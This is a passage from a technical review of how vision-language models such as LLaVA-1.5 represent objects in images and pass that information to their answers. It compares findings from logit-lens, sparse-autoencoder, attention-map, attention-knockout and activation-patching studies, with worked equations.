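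GPT-5 scored the results, using the picture with a small region marked and the top five words for a token in that region. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word described something in the region, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the picture. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% when compared with the model's input word vectors, and 24% with the logit lens.

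These rates are not comparable with the 23.7% reported by Neo and colleagues, because the judge's standard is much looser than theirs. They accepted only the exact category as the top word on the object. The captions may also favour LatentLens, because they consist largely of words for visible things, which are more likely to fit a photograph by chance than an arbitrary token from the vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may have influenced the scores.

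With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of tokens were interpretable in the lower layers of the nine models the team trained, but in most of those models the share rose sharply in later layers, which agrees with Neo and colleagues' findings. With LatentLens, the share was already 60–85% at the input for almost all nine models and stayed in that range. LatentLens also did better than the other two methods on six existing models, though its results were weaker on some. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 55–62%, while two larger models averaged only 33–35%.

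The stored vectors also suggest why the older methods fail in the early layers. Visual tokens at the input were usually most similar to text vectors from the middle of the language model, often from layer 8 or 16. The projector seems to produce vectors like those of words the model has already partly processed, which resemble neither the raw word vectors at the input nor the predictions at the output. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) also reports early alignment between visual tokens and language, and notes that other researchers find it only in the middle layers.

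### Sparse features

Part of this disagreement may come from the use of a different readout method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large learned set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so one might be labelled "dogs" and another "the colour red". Unlike the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder can be trained separately on each layer.

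*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) connected CLIP to the language model Gemma-2-2B and trained only a linear projector between them. Because the language model stayed unchanged, the study could use existing autoencoders trained on its text vectors. In the early layers, these autoencoders reconstructed visual tokens poorly, and the most active features seldom matched the picture. Both improved in later layers, levelling off around layer 18 of 26.

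Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found this late alignment in Gemma models, but visual tokens in LLaMA-3.1-8B never came to fit the text autoencoders well. When they trained the projector to produce tokens that the autoencoders could reconstruct, alignment was immediate in all the models tested. The layer at which visual tokens start to look like text therefore depends on how the projector was trained.

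The results from LatentLens and the autoencoders are probably compatible. An autoencoder for layer 2 has learned the features of text at layer 2. If an early visual token resembles text from layer 8 or 16, that autoencoder will reconstruct it badly, while LatentLens will find a match. On this reading, the category is present from the input onwards, and its similarity to the text at the same layer and to the model's output words develops later.

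Kravets and colleagues also checked whether the visual token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the box around that object. With CLIP as the encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the token was inside the box only 20.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for DINOv2. The CLIP result appears to conflict with the ablation results for LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP. But the test covers only the most active token for each feature. A background token could activate the feature most strongly even if the tokens on the object carry most of the information that the model uses.

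*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input, using sparse features. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. The team trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, with about 164,000 features per layer and 48 active at a time.

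Features that responded to both how an object looks and what it means appeared only from about layer 20. Earlier features mostly responded to either images or text. Even late in the network, some features grouped sea otters with seals and beavers, which look alike. This suggests that the model retains a visual description of an object alongside its category. The late emergence of shared features does not conflict with LatentLens, because a visual token can resemble the word "otter" without activating the same feed-forward features as that word.

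The evidence is fairly thin, however, because it comes from one model and experts interpreted the features by hand, partly from maps of the encoder's attention that sometimes failed to show the relevant region. Gemma-3 also lets all image tokens attend to one another inside the language model, whereas LLaVA does not, so the same layers may function differently in the two models.

### Where a token sits in the picture

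Information about position changes across layers differently from information about category. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each visual token's row and column, using separate probes for the projector and for every layer of the encoder and language model. They trained the probes on 50,000 ImageNet images and tested them on 10,000.

The probes could decode position from the early encoder layers, but hardly from the last ones. This is consistent with how CLIP-like encoders are trained, since matching a picture to a caption rarely requires exact positions. Accuracy was still low at the start of the language model, then rose quickly. It peaked at layer 12 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, layer 13 in the 13-billion version and layer 7 in InternVL-3.5.

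The language model can recover position because the tokens always arrive row by row. A token's place in the sequence roughly indicates its row, but finding its column also requires information about where each row begins. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the four corners of the picture remained easy to identify after the projector. They suggest that the language model uses these corners to infer the length of a row, and the probes were indeed more accurate near the inferred row ends. The box scores also collapsed when the team shuffled all the visual tokens, which suggests that the models rely on token order.

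The results for position (layer 12) and category (layer 25) don't establish where LLaVA computes each one, because the first comes from a trained probe and the second from the logit lens, which works best near the output. A trained probe for category might well peak much earlier.

### Editing what the lens finds

*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) edited the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP and checked whether the caption changed, to test whether the models use what the lens finds. In both models, the developers trained only the network between the encoder and the language model.

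An object's "internal confidence" is the highest probability that the logit lens gives its name at any visual position in any layer. Objects in the picture tended to have higher values than absent ones. The values also showed roughly where an object was. When they were used to separate an object from its background, the average overlap with the correct region was 54%, compared with 39% for the model's raw attention weights.

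The editing method, ProjectAway, needs a vector $t$ for the object's name. Jiang and colleagues obtained it by running the name through the language model as text and recording the vector at a chosen layer. They then changed every visual token $k$ whose dot product with $t$ was positive:

$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t$$

Take $k = (3, 1)$ and $t = (1, 1)$. The dot product is 4 and $\lVert t\rVert^2$ is 2, so $\alpha = 1$ gives $k' = (3,1) - 2\,(1,1) = (1,-1)$. The dot product of $k'$ and $t$ is zero, so the edit has removed the part of $k$ that pointed along $t$. For LLaVA, the team used $\alpha = 3.5$, which gives $k' = (-4,-6)$ and a dot product of −10, so the edit pushes the token strongly in the opposite direction. This tests whether the direction can influence the caption, but it does more than remove the object.

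The effect depended heavily on whether the object was actually in the picture. The table shows how often an object disappeared from the caption after the team edited out that object alone, in tests on 5,000 COCO pictures.

| Object in the original caption | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (not in the picture) | 86.0% | 83.3% |
| Correctly identified | 6.9% | 16.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that hallucinated objects are more weakly represented in the visual tokens than real ones, and therefore easier to erase. That is plausible, but their choice of settings exaggerates the contrast, because they searched for the layers and the value of $\alpha$ that removed the most hallucinations and rejected settings that reduced the number of correctly identified objects. At higher values of $\alpha$, real objects disappeared too, though the captions eventually became nonsense.

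In LLaVA, a real object can survive an edit that reverses its name's direction at every visual position where that direction was present. The edit changed the visual tokens at layer 19, using a text vector from layer 21. By layer 19, attention may already have copied the category to the text positions, which the edit left unchanged. The visual tokens may also hold the category in several directions, of which $t$ is only one. Either would explain why the object survives.

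The vector $t$ is also not the row of the output matrix that the logit lens uses for the object's name. The experiment therefore shows that a text-like direction in the visual tokens affects the caption, but it doesn't quite show that the model uses the information that the logit lens decodes.

Edits with sparse features can be more specific. Kravets and colleagues added or subtracted a feature's direction only at chosen patches, to remove or replace an object without changing the rest of the scene. They report improvements of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement over the best methods that edit the vision encoder. But their projector had been trained to fit the text features, so the result shows that visual tokens can work this way, not that LLaVA's do. Yang and colleagues used a Gemma-3 that was unmodified except for transcoders replacing its feed-forward layers. They suppressed the visual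 features for Mars in a picture of Mars and activated those for Earth, and the later features and the answer changed to match Earth.

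## By what route does it reach the answer, and what do attention maps show?

A VLM produces the word "cup" at the last position of its sequence, often hundreds of positions after the tokens that cover the cup. Only attention carries information between positions, so attention heads must move the object's category out of those tokens. They may move it straight to the last position (the direct route) or through other positions, such as the words of the question (an indirect route). Researchers have looked for the route by plotting attention weights and by blocking attention.

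### What an attention map measures

An attention map displays attention weights as a picture. For LLaVA-1.5, a researcher takes the weights from one text position to the 576 visual tokens, arranges them in a 24 × 24 grid and lays the grid over the photograph. Each head in each layer produces a different map for the same text position, so most published maps are averages.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, average over the heads and then over a chosen set of layers:

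$$e_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the weight on patch $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, $H$ is the number of heads and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of chosen layers. The team chose these layers using about 100 pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer, and kept the 10% of layers whose weights best separated marked patches from unmarked ones. The map therefore shows the layers that agree best with the human markings, and maps from other layers may look quite different.

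Averaging also hides how many heads attend to a patch. If one head out of 32 gives the patch a weight of 0.64 and the others give it nothing, the average is 0.02. The average is the same if all 32 heads give it 0.02.

A map of the visual tokens also doesn't show how much attention the image gets overall, because each position divides a total weight of one among all the tokens it can attend to, including text. Liu and colleagues therefore compute relative attention per token (RAPT), which is the average weight on the tokens in one part of the input divided by the average weight on all input tokens. If 576 visual tokens share 40% of the attention and 64 text tokens share 60%, RAPT is (0.4/576) × 640 ≈ 0.44 for the image and (0.6/64) × 640 = 6 for the text. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, text received more attention per token than the image at every layer, although the image received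 relatively more in the later layers.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found a similar imbalance in InternVL2-76B, a much larger model. When it described a picture, the instruction tokens made up less than 5% of the sequence but received over 60% of the attention from the generated words. The instruction was only "describe the image", so its words carried too little information to explain that much attention. There is evidence both that those positions hold more information than the words themselves and that attention weights are a poor guide to what a position holds.

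### Attention sinks

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, examined patches in LLaVA-1.5's attention maps that were bright for no apparent reason. The same patches were bright whether the text token was "knife" or "cup", and most of them lay in the background. The vectors at these positions had extreme values in entries 1415 and 2533, as did the vector of the special marker that opens every text sequence. Text-only language models give that marker a large attention weight whatever the text. Researchers call this an attention sink, and Kang and colleagues call the bright patches visual sink tokens. They count a token as a sink if either entry is at least 20 times the root mean square of all the entries in its vector.

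The team then stopped the text positions from attending to the visual sinks, and the model's performance hardly changed. Masking the same number of random visual tokens lowered performance significantly, which is a little surprising because Neo and colleagues could overwrite 40 random tokens with almost no effect. The two experiments probably differed in the number of tokens or the difficulty of the questions.

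A sink can have a large weight and little effect because a head multiplies each weight by a transformed version of the vector at that position. Kang and colleagues measure what position $j$ adds to position $i$ by the length of the product:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.4 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while a cup patch has a weight of 0.05 and a transformed vector of length 2. The sink contributes 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and the cup patch 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, although the sink is eight times as bright on the map. In LLaVA-1.5, visual sinks contributed much less than other visual tokens. Even a large contribution doesn't show that the model uses the information, because later layers may ignore or cancel what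 a head adds.

If the attention weight on sinks does nothing, moving it to other tokens might help. Kang and colleagues took 60% of the weight on sink tokens, including text sinks, and spread it over the other visual tokens. They did this only in heads that already gave most of their visual attention to tokens other than sinks. LLaVA-1.5's score on GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, rose from 62.0 to 63.5. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer generate responses and scored zero on all three benchmarks in that test.

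The weight on sinks has a function, which is probably to give a head a token to attend to that contributes almost nothing. A head's weights must sum to one, so even a head with nothing to add at some position has to put its weight somewhere. If this explanation is right, a bright sink marks a head that is temporarily inactive.

Sinks probably affect other teams' maps too. Before using a map, Liu and colleagues look for patches more than ten times as bright as every neighbour and replace them with the neighbours' average. They think these patches are bright because they share textures or edges with the relevant region, but visual sinks would also produce isolated bright spots in the background. Changing the question should distinguish the two explanations, because a sink should stay bright and a patch that merely resembles the relevant region should not.

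### Correct maps with wrong answers

Liu and colleagues also compared attention to relevant and irrelevant patches in VisualCoT, a dataset in which people marked the region needed to answer each question. In the later layers of models from several families, relevant patches received more attention than irrelevant ones, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one case the attention map highlighted the right region, but the model wrongly linked "logitech" to "nano receiver", perhaps because the two often appear together in text. The team calls this pattern "seeing but not believing" and concludes that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

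Attention weights show only where the model attends. If an image's resolution is too low for small print to be legible, a head can give the right patches a high weight and still get nothing useful from them. So when the attention map is correct but the answer is wrong, poor perception may still be the cause.

The team also used the map to highlight the relevant region in the photograph and ran the model again. Accuracy improved across LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training. This is good evidence that the maps find useful regions. But the highlighted photograph also goes through the vision encoder, which may produce better visual tokens from it. To show that the original tokens were good enough, a researcher would have to keep them unchanged and change only how the language model attends to them.

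Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for success in four simulated environments. In one, it had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and in another, solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training also raised its scores on questions about still pictures, such as how many holes a lake had, by up to about 11 percentage points.

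To find out what had changed, Zhang, Liao and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes on the encoder's output and on two layers of the language model, at eleven stages of training. For the lake, probe accuracy stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% on the encoder's output but rose from 80.6% to 91.7% on the language model's middle layer. For Sokoban, it stayed between 20.7% and 23.6% on the encoder's output and rose from 47.9% to 63.6% on the middle layer. They infer that reinforcement learning improved how the model uses visual information more than how it extracts it.

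The encoder's output must contain information about the holes that the encoder probe could not extract, though. Before any reinforcement learning, the language model's middle layer already gave 80.6% on the lake pictures, and everything it held about the picture had come from the encoder. The information the probe missed could have changed during training without affecting the probe's score, and the team acknowledges that a stable score does not rule out changes in the encoder's vectors.

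During training, RAPT for visual tokens rose from 0.340 to 0.358 and RAPT for text fell from 2.698 to 2.660. To see whether more attention to the image could explain the better answers, the team went back to the original model and added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of all visual tokens, before the softmax, in the later half of the layers. This multiplies the weight of every visual token, relative to text, by $e^{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, an image that had 20% of a head's attention would get

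$$\frac{0.2\,e}{0.2\,e+0.8}\approx 40\%$$

The visual tokens keep the same weights relative to each other and are unchanged at the input. Accuracy rose by 5.0, 1.1, 2.9 and 1.8 points in the four environments. Adding the constant to text tokens rather than visual ones lowered accuracy in three environments and left it unchanged in the fourth.

These gains are modest and the test sets are small. The card game in which accuracy rose by 1.1 points had 180 test pictures, so the gain amounts to two more correct answers. The added constant may also change attention far more than reinforcement learning did. When the team trained $\lambda$ instead of fixing it, RAPT for visual tokens in Sokoban rose from 0.411 to 0.632, about twelve times the increase from reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that extra attention to the image can help, but not whether the much smaller shift during reinforcement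 learning caused the improvement.

### How attention knockout works

For an attention knockout, the researcher chooses a set of source positions $S$, a set of target positions $T$ and some layers. In every head of those layers, the mask becomes

$$M_{rc} = -\infty \quad \text{for } r \in T,\; c \in S$$

where $r$ is the position that attends and $c$ the position it attends to. As with the causal mask, the blocked weights become zero, so the target positions receive nothing directly from the source positions in those layers. The vectors at the source positions are unchanged, and other positions can still attend to them. Token ablation is broader, because overwriting a token at the input removes its information from every route at once.

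After a knockout, the remaining weights grow because they must still sum to one. A head that gave 0.5 to the question, 0.3 to the cup and 0.2 to everything else would give 0.71 to the question and 0.29 to the rest once the cup is blocked. This change may cause part of any damage, which is a reason to compare the result with a knockout of other tokens.

Blocking one layer at a time tends to underestimate a connection. The residual stream preserves much of what the object tokens hold from one layer to the next, so a position that can't attend to them in layer 15 may get the same information in layer 14 or 16. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that blocking a single layer did less damage than blocking several consecutive layers, especially to object naming. Researchers therefore block a window of layers, typically four to ten. This is less precise, because a drop from blocking layers 15–24 doesn't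 show which of the ten layers, or which heads, matter. Researchers address that question by patching single heads.

### How many answers need the direct route?

Neo and colleagues applied knockout to LLaVA-1.5, using the 100 open questions from their ablation study, such as "What is on the bed?", and starting each answer with "It is a". The table shows how much performance remained when the last position could not attend to various visual tokens, where 1.00 means no effect and 0.00 means every answer was wrong.

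| Tokens blocked from the last position | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 15–24 | Layers 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one-token border | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two-token border | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All except object and one-token border | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Neo and colleagues conclude that the model uses context from the rest of the picture in earlier layers, then extracts object information directly from the object tokens in the middle-to-late layers. Blocking the object and its border in layers 15–24 reduces performance by 18%, which shows that the direct route exists. In LLaVA-Phi-3, a similar model, blocking also reduced performance most in the middle-to-late layers.

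But most answers do not need that route. When the last position could not attend to the object or its border in any layer, performance fell by only 33%. In the ablation study with the same kind of question, overwriting the object and its border at the input made 87% of correct answers wrong. At least half of the answers (87% − 33% = 54%) therefore seem to depend on object information that reaches the last position some other way. It could travel through the words of the question, through "It is", or through visual tokens that come later in the sequence.

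### The route through the question

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that visual information reaches the answer through the question tokens. They used six types of question from GQA, with about 920 examples of each, and kept only those the model answered correctly. Their main model was the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers. They blocked nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

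Blocking attention from the last position to the image made almost no difference for five of the six types. Blocking attention from the last position to the question, in the middle layers, lowered the probability by up to about 30%. This drop alone doesn't show that visual information reaches the last position through the question, because the last position also needs the question to determine what to answer. Blocking attention from the question to the image gives stronger evidence. It lowered the probability by about 60% on average when the window was centred on the first few layers (roughly 0 to 4), and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the types.

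The team then separated the patches that overlapped an object mentioned in the question from all the others. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the drop around layer 10. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues infer that the question's positions first receive general information about the scene and then details of the relevant objects. The result suggests this order, but the other patches usually cover much more of the picture, so blocking them removes more information of every kind. The windows also overlap, since one centred on layer 4 reaches layer 8 and one centred on layer 10 starts at layer 6.

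Logit lens results matched this timing. At the last position, the probability of the correct answer in lower case rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers, soon after the object information had reached the question. In later layers, the capitalised form replaced the lower-case one.

The questions may explain much of why these results differ from those of Neo and colleagues. Three of the six GQA question types offer the answer as an option, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The model can gather evidence at the word "wood" and then copy that word to the last position. A fourth type needs only "yes" or "no". GQA questions also tend to name the object, so the door's features can collect at the word "door". The question "What is on the bed?" contains neither the answer nor a related object, so the model has to produce "cup" from the picture. Consistent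 with this explanation, the one GQA type with a small direct effect from the image was an open question about an attribute, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

The measurements differ too. If an answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.63, it has lost 30% by the measure that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues use, but the model would still give that answer. Blocking a nine-layer window also leaves 31 of the 40 layers open, so the last position could still get information from the image through those layers. Neo and colleagues found the largest loss only when they blocked every layer.

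Kaduri and colleagues also tested a prompt that names no object. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 COCO pictures and blocked attention from the generated words to the image in every layer, so visual information could reach the description only through the instruction's tokens. A language model then listed the objects in the original and altered descriptions and compared them with an F1 score, which penalises both omitted and invented objects. If the original names ten objects and the altered version names six, four of them shared, the score is 2 × 4 / (10 + 6) = 0.5.

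The altered descriptions scored 0.4 on average, about half the attainable score. Even with hardly any intervention, the score only reaches about 0.8, because judgements about what counts as the same object are inconsistent. The altered descriptions still included prominent objects and some spatial relations. The positions of the words "describe the image" evidently hold a rough summary of the picture, which helps explain why they receive so much attention.

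The reverse experiment blocked attention from the instruction to the image but let the generated words attend to it. The score fell to zero. Kaduri and colleagues take this as confirmation that the instruction's positions play a critical role in representing the image. The zero score may also reflect a more general breakdown, because the model no longer produced meaningful responses. A model that only lacked information about objects would more likely give a poor description than none.

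The direct route is also more useful for descriptions than for short answers. The model computes the instruction's vectors once, before it generates anything, so they can't cover every detail. Each generated word is a new position that can attend to the image again. Kaduri and colleagues found that words for particular objects and attributes attended strongly to the matching image regions, and concluded that the model takes details from those regions and general content from the instruction's vectors.

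### Is there a summary in the late visual tokens?

Information may also pass through certain visual tokens on its way to the answer. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2 using a collection of 9,700 factual questions about pictures. They found that a small, consistent subset of visual tokens carries information from the image to the early layers of the language model, where the model draws on stored facts.

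Neo and colleagues tested whether the last row of visual tokens, which they call late visual tokens, serves as a summary of the image. This is plausible because, under the causal mask, only tokens in the last row can attend to every row. They blocked the last row from attending to all other visual tokens, first in each window of layers and then in all layers. Performance stayed at 1.00 throughout, and blocking had minimal effect in LLaVA-Phi-3 as well.

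This rules out a summary that the language model builds in the last row and needs for naming objects, but not one already in the visual tokens when they enter the language model. Basu and colleagues describe these tokens as the output of the vision encoder, which has no causal mask. If the encoder stored a summary in certain tokens, blocking attention between visual tokens in the language model would leave it intact.

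The tasks also require different things. To answer a factual question about a picture of a building, the model has to recognise the building and then retrieve something it learned in training, such as who designed it. Early access to a compact description could help with that retrieval. The model needs to retrieve only a word when it names a cup on a bed. Neo and colleagues note that they studied a simpler task. Running their last-row test on the factual questions would show whether the difference in tasks explains the disagreement.

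### At what depth does the information leave the object?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked both the direct route and the route through the question at once, by preventing every position after the image from attending to the object tokens. Information could still pass from the object tokens to later visual tokens, and from those to the positions after the image. They blocked four layers at a time and measured how well the models named objects and drew boxes.

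In both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, blocking did the most damage in the early-to-middle layers and hardly any in later ones. In InternVL-3.5, the largest drop came from blocking in the middle-to-late layers. Blocking generally harmed the boxes more than the names. In LLaVA, it harmed the boxes most around layers 12 and 13, where linear probes also decoded a token's position best. This fits the team's proposal that the model first identifies the object and then determines its extent.

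The LLaVA result appears to place the transfer in earlier layers than the result from Neo and colleagues, who found the largest effect in layers 15–24. The two results are compatible if the question's positions take information from the object first and the last position does so later. Neo and colleagues blocked only the last position, so they could not detect the earlier transfer.

It is unclear why the transfer happens later in InternVL-3.5. The model has a different encoder and language model, and it usually receives the object in both a tile and the thumbnail. Late transfer doesn't seem to be a general feature of the InternVL family. In InternVL2-76B, Kaduri and colleagues found that blocking image tokens from layer 40 onwards hardly affected descriptions, and that most of the transfer happened between layers 20 and 40, in the first half of the network.

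Knockout results also change how to read late attention maps. In LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues found that attention focused most sharply on the relevant region in roughly layers 16–26 of 32. Some visual information still moves directly to the last position in these layers, but much of it has already reached the text by then. A bright patch over the cup in layer 25 may therefore show attention to tokens that are no longer needed for the answer.

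## Which layers and attention heads cause the answer?

Attention knockout can locate the transfer of a cup's category to within a window of several layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a window of ten layers contains 320 attention heads, and knockout blocks them all at once. Activation patching, also known as causal tracing or causal mediation analysis, can test a single head. The researcher copies the head's output from a run on one picture into a run on another and measures how much the answer shifts toward the first picture's answer.

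### How activation patching works

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure for text models in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). For a picture of a cup, the steps are as follows.

1. The researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a photograph of a table with a cup and the same photograph with the cup erased. The question, "Is there a cup in the image?", stays the same.
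2. The model processes the first photograph, and the researcher saves its internal vectors. This is the source run.
3. The model processes the second photograph, and the researcher records the probability of "Yes". This is the base run.
4. The researcher repeats the base run but overwrites one vector, such as the output of one head at the last position, with the saved vector from the source run. All later layers then compute from the altered state.
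5. The researcher compares the new probability of "Yes" with those from the two unaltered runs, then repeats step 4 for the next head.

In this example, the base run fails because the cup is missing, and the patch may restore the answer. If it does, the copied vector is sufficient to bring the answer back in that setting. The researcher can also patch in the other direction, copying a vector from the run without the cup into the run with the cup. If this breaks the answer, the original vector was necessary.

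The two tests can give opposite results for the same head. Suppose the answer depends on two heads, A and B.

| How the answer depends on the heads | Restoring A alone in the broken run | Breaking A alone in the good run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| It needs either A or B | Answer restored | No effect |

For naming, InternVL-3.5's two copies of an object, in the thumbnail and the tiles, resemble the second row.

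A successful restoration also does not by itself show where the model computes the answer. A vector saved at layer 20 of the source run reflects what the first 19 layers computed with the cup in view, so it can restore the answer even if layer 20 only passes the information on. To help distinguish layers that compute the information from layers that pass it on, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which the copied vector reaches only one chosen later component.

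### Why the pair of pictures decides the result

Patching detects only components that behave differently in the two runs. If one photograph shows a cup on a kitchen table and the other shows the same table without the cup, patching should detect a head that carries "cup" but will not detect one that carries "kitchen". Replacing the cup with a bowl would test category more narrowly, because both photographs would contain an object in the same place. Changing a red cup to a blue one would test colour.

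*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023), the first causal tracing study of a VLM, used noise instead of a second picture. It studied BLIP, an older model that keeps the image out of the text sequence. BLIP's question tokens draw on 577 image vectors through cross-attention, in which the keys and values come from a different sequence. The team multiplied the image vectors by Gaussian noise, then restored one vector at a time in the layers that process the text. Across 200 questions about colour, restoring a vector had much effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and in the last three layers of the decoder that writes the answer.

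Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may not use the image until the end, or that its last layers may override the earlier ones. The second explanation seems more likely given BLIP's design, because after a repair in layer 3, the later layers still draw on the noisy image and can undo the repair.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, compared noise with pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. In both BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, noise identified only the last feed-forward layer as important, while the photograph pairs identified the middle layers. The team also made pairs by repainting one part of a photograph with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In BLIP, these pairs gave results much like those from the photograph pairs, which is fairly good evidence that noise had hidden the middle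 layers' effect. The team also argued that studies of text models find the middle layers important, but this is weaker evidence because a VLM need not work the same way.

In a pair of photographs, the puppy and the goat appear in different places on different lawns, so the same patch may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the other. Copying a single visual token between them would therefore not make sense. Golovanevsky and colleagues copied vectors between text positions instead, which still makes sense when the images don't line up.

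Schaumlöffel and colleagues paired each photograph with the version in which they had erased the object. This changes less of the image than the other two methods because the rest of the scene stays in place, but it tests for the object's presence as well as its category. A head that responded only to the presence of something on the table would therefore also show an effect.

### The mediation fraction

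To score each patch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues use the mediation fraction:

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{source}}}$$

Here $P$ is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the correct answer. For an answer of one token, it is 1 divided by the probability of that token, so complete certainty in the correct token gives 1. For a longer answer, such as the coordinates of a box, it is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The team gave the model the correct answer token by token and left fixed characters such as brackets out of the calculation, because the model predicts them almost perfectly whatever the picture shows.

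Suppose perplexity is 9.0 without the cup, 1.5 with it, and 6.0 without it but with one head's output copied in. The mediation fraction is (9.0 − 6.0)/(9.0 − 1.5) = 0.4, so the patch closes 40% of the gap. The fraction is 0 if the patch makes no difference, and would be −0.2 if the patch raised perplexity to 10.5.

The result depends on the measure. For a one-token answer, these perplexities correspond to probabilities of 11%, 67% and 17%, so the same patch closes only 10% of the gap in probability. Mediation fractions are useful for ranking heads within an experiment, but they are not comparable with the probability-based recovery rates that other teams report.

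### A few heads in the middle layers

Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched each attention head separately on 50 pairs of pictures, copying the head's output at the prompt's text positions. For naming, they asked whether the object was present, because objects can be listed in any order, which makes the perplexity of a list too noisy. Nearly all heads scored close to zero. The exceptions were mostly in layers 11–16 in LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16–22 in InternVL-3.5, roughly where attention knockout had done the most damage.

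The team concludes that naming and drawing boxes depend on largely distinct heads. In LLaVA, only two heads scored in the top ten for both tasks, and in InternVL only one did. Among the top 50, the tasks shared 20 heads in the smaller LLaVA, 15 in the larger one and 18 in InternVL.

This is a fair description of the top ten heads, but the longer lists overlap far more than chance would predict. The smaller LLaVA has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 50 would share about 50 × 50/1,024 ≈ 2.4. If both lists were drawn at random from only the 192 heads in layers 11–16, they would share about 13. Much of the overlap may therefore come from both tasks using the same layers.

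Many heads had negative scores, especially in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that some vectors from the original picture conflict with those from the edited one. A negative score may therefore come from mixing vectors from two runs, so it is poor evidence that a head makes the correct answer less likely in normal use.

Restoration tests only sufficiency, so the team also removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, starting with the highest-ranked. Box accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of heads with scores near zero. This supports the ranking, but the heads with scores near zero come largely from other layers, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the importance of the highest-ranked heads from that of their layers. Removing random heads from the same layers would be a stricter control.

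Removing the top naming heads also made the boxes much less accurate. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model first identifies the object and then locates it. But the top 50 naming heads include many box-drawing heads, and removing those would harm the boxes whether or not the model identifies the object first. Removing only the naming heads that are not also box-drawing heads would be a more convincing test. The team measured only box accuracy, so the experiment does not show that the naming heads are necessary for naming.

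Golovanevsky and colleagues used pairs of photographs and found that a similar part of LLaVA-1.5 affects the answer. Twelve heads, all in layers 14–20, had consistently large effects when the picture changed but not when the text did. They patched these heads at the end of the prompt ("Assistant:"), whereas Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched all the text positions. Their layers are slightly later than Schaumlöffel's, which fits the earlier finding that information often reaches the question before the last position.

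Another group of LLaVA heads mattered both when the team changed the picture and when it changed the text. According to their attention maps, these heads mostly reduced attention to a few uninformative patches with extremely high average attention scores. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that LLaVA's attention heads, unlike BLIP's, do not link words to image regions. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the maps leave out the twelve heads that respond only to the picture.

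### Following an object through the whole model

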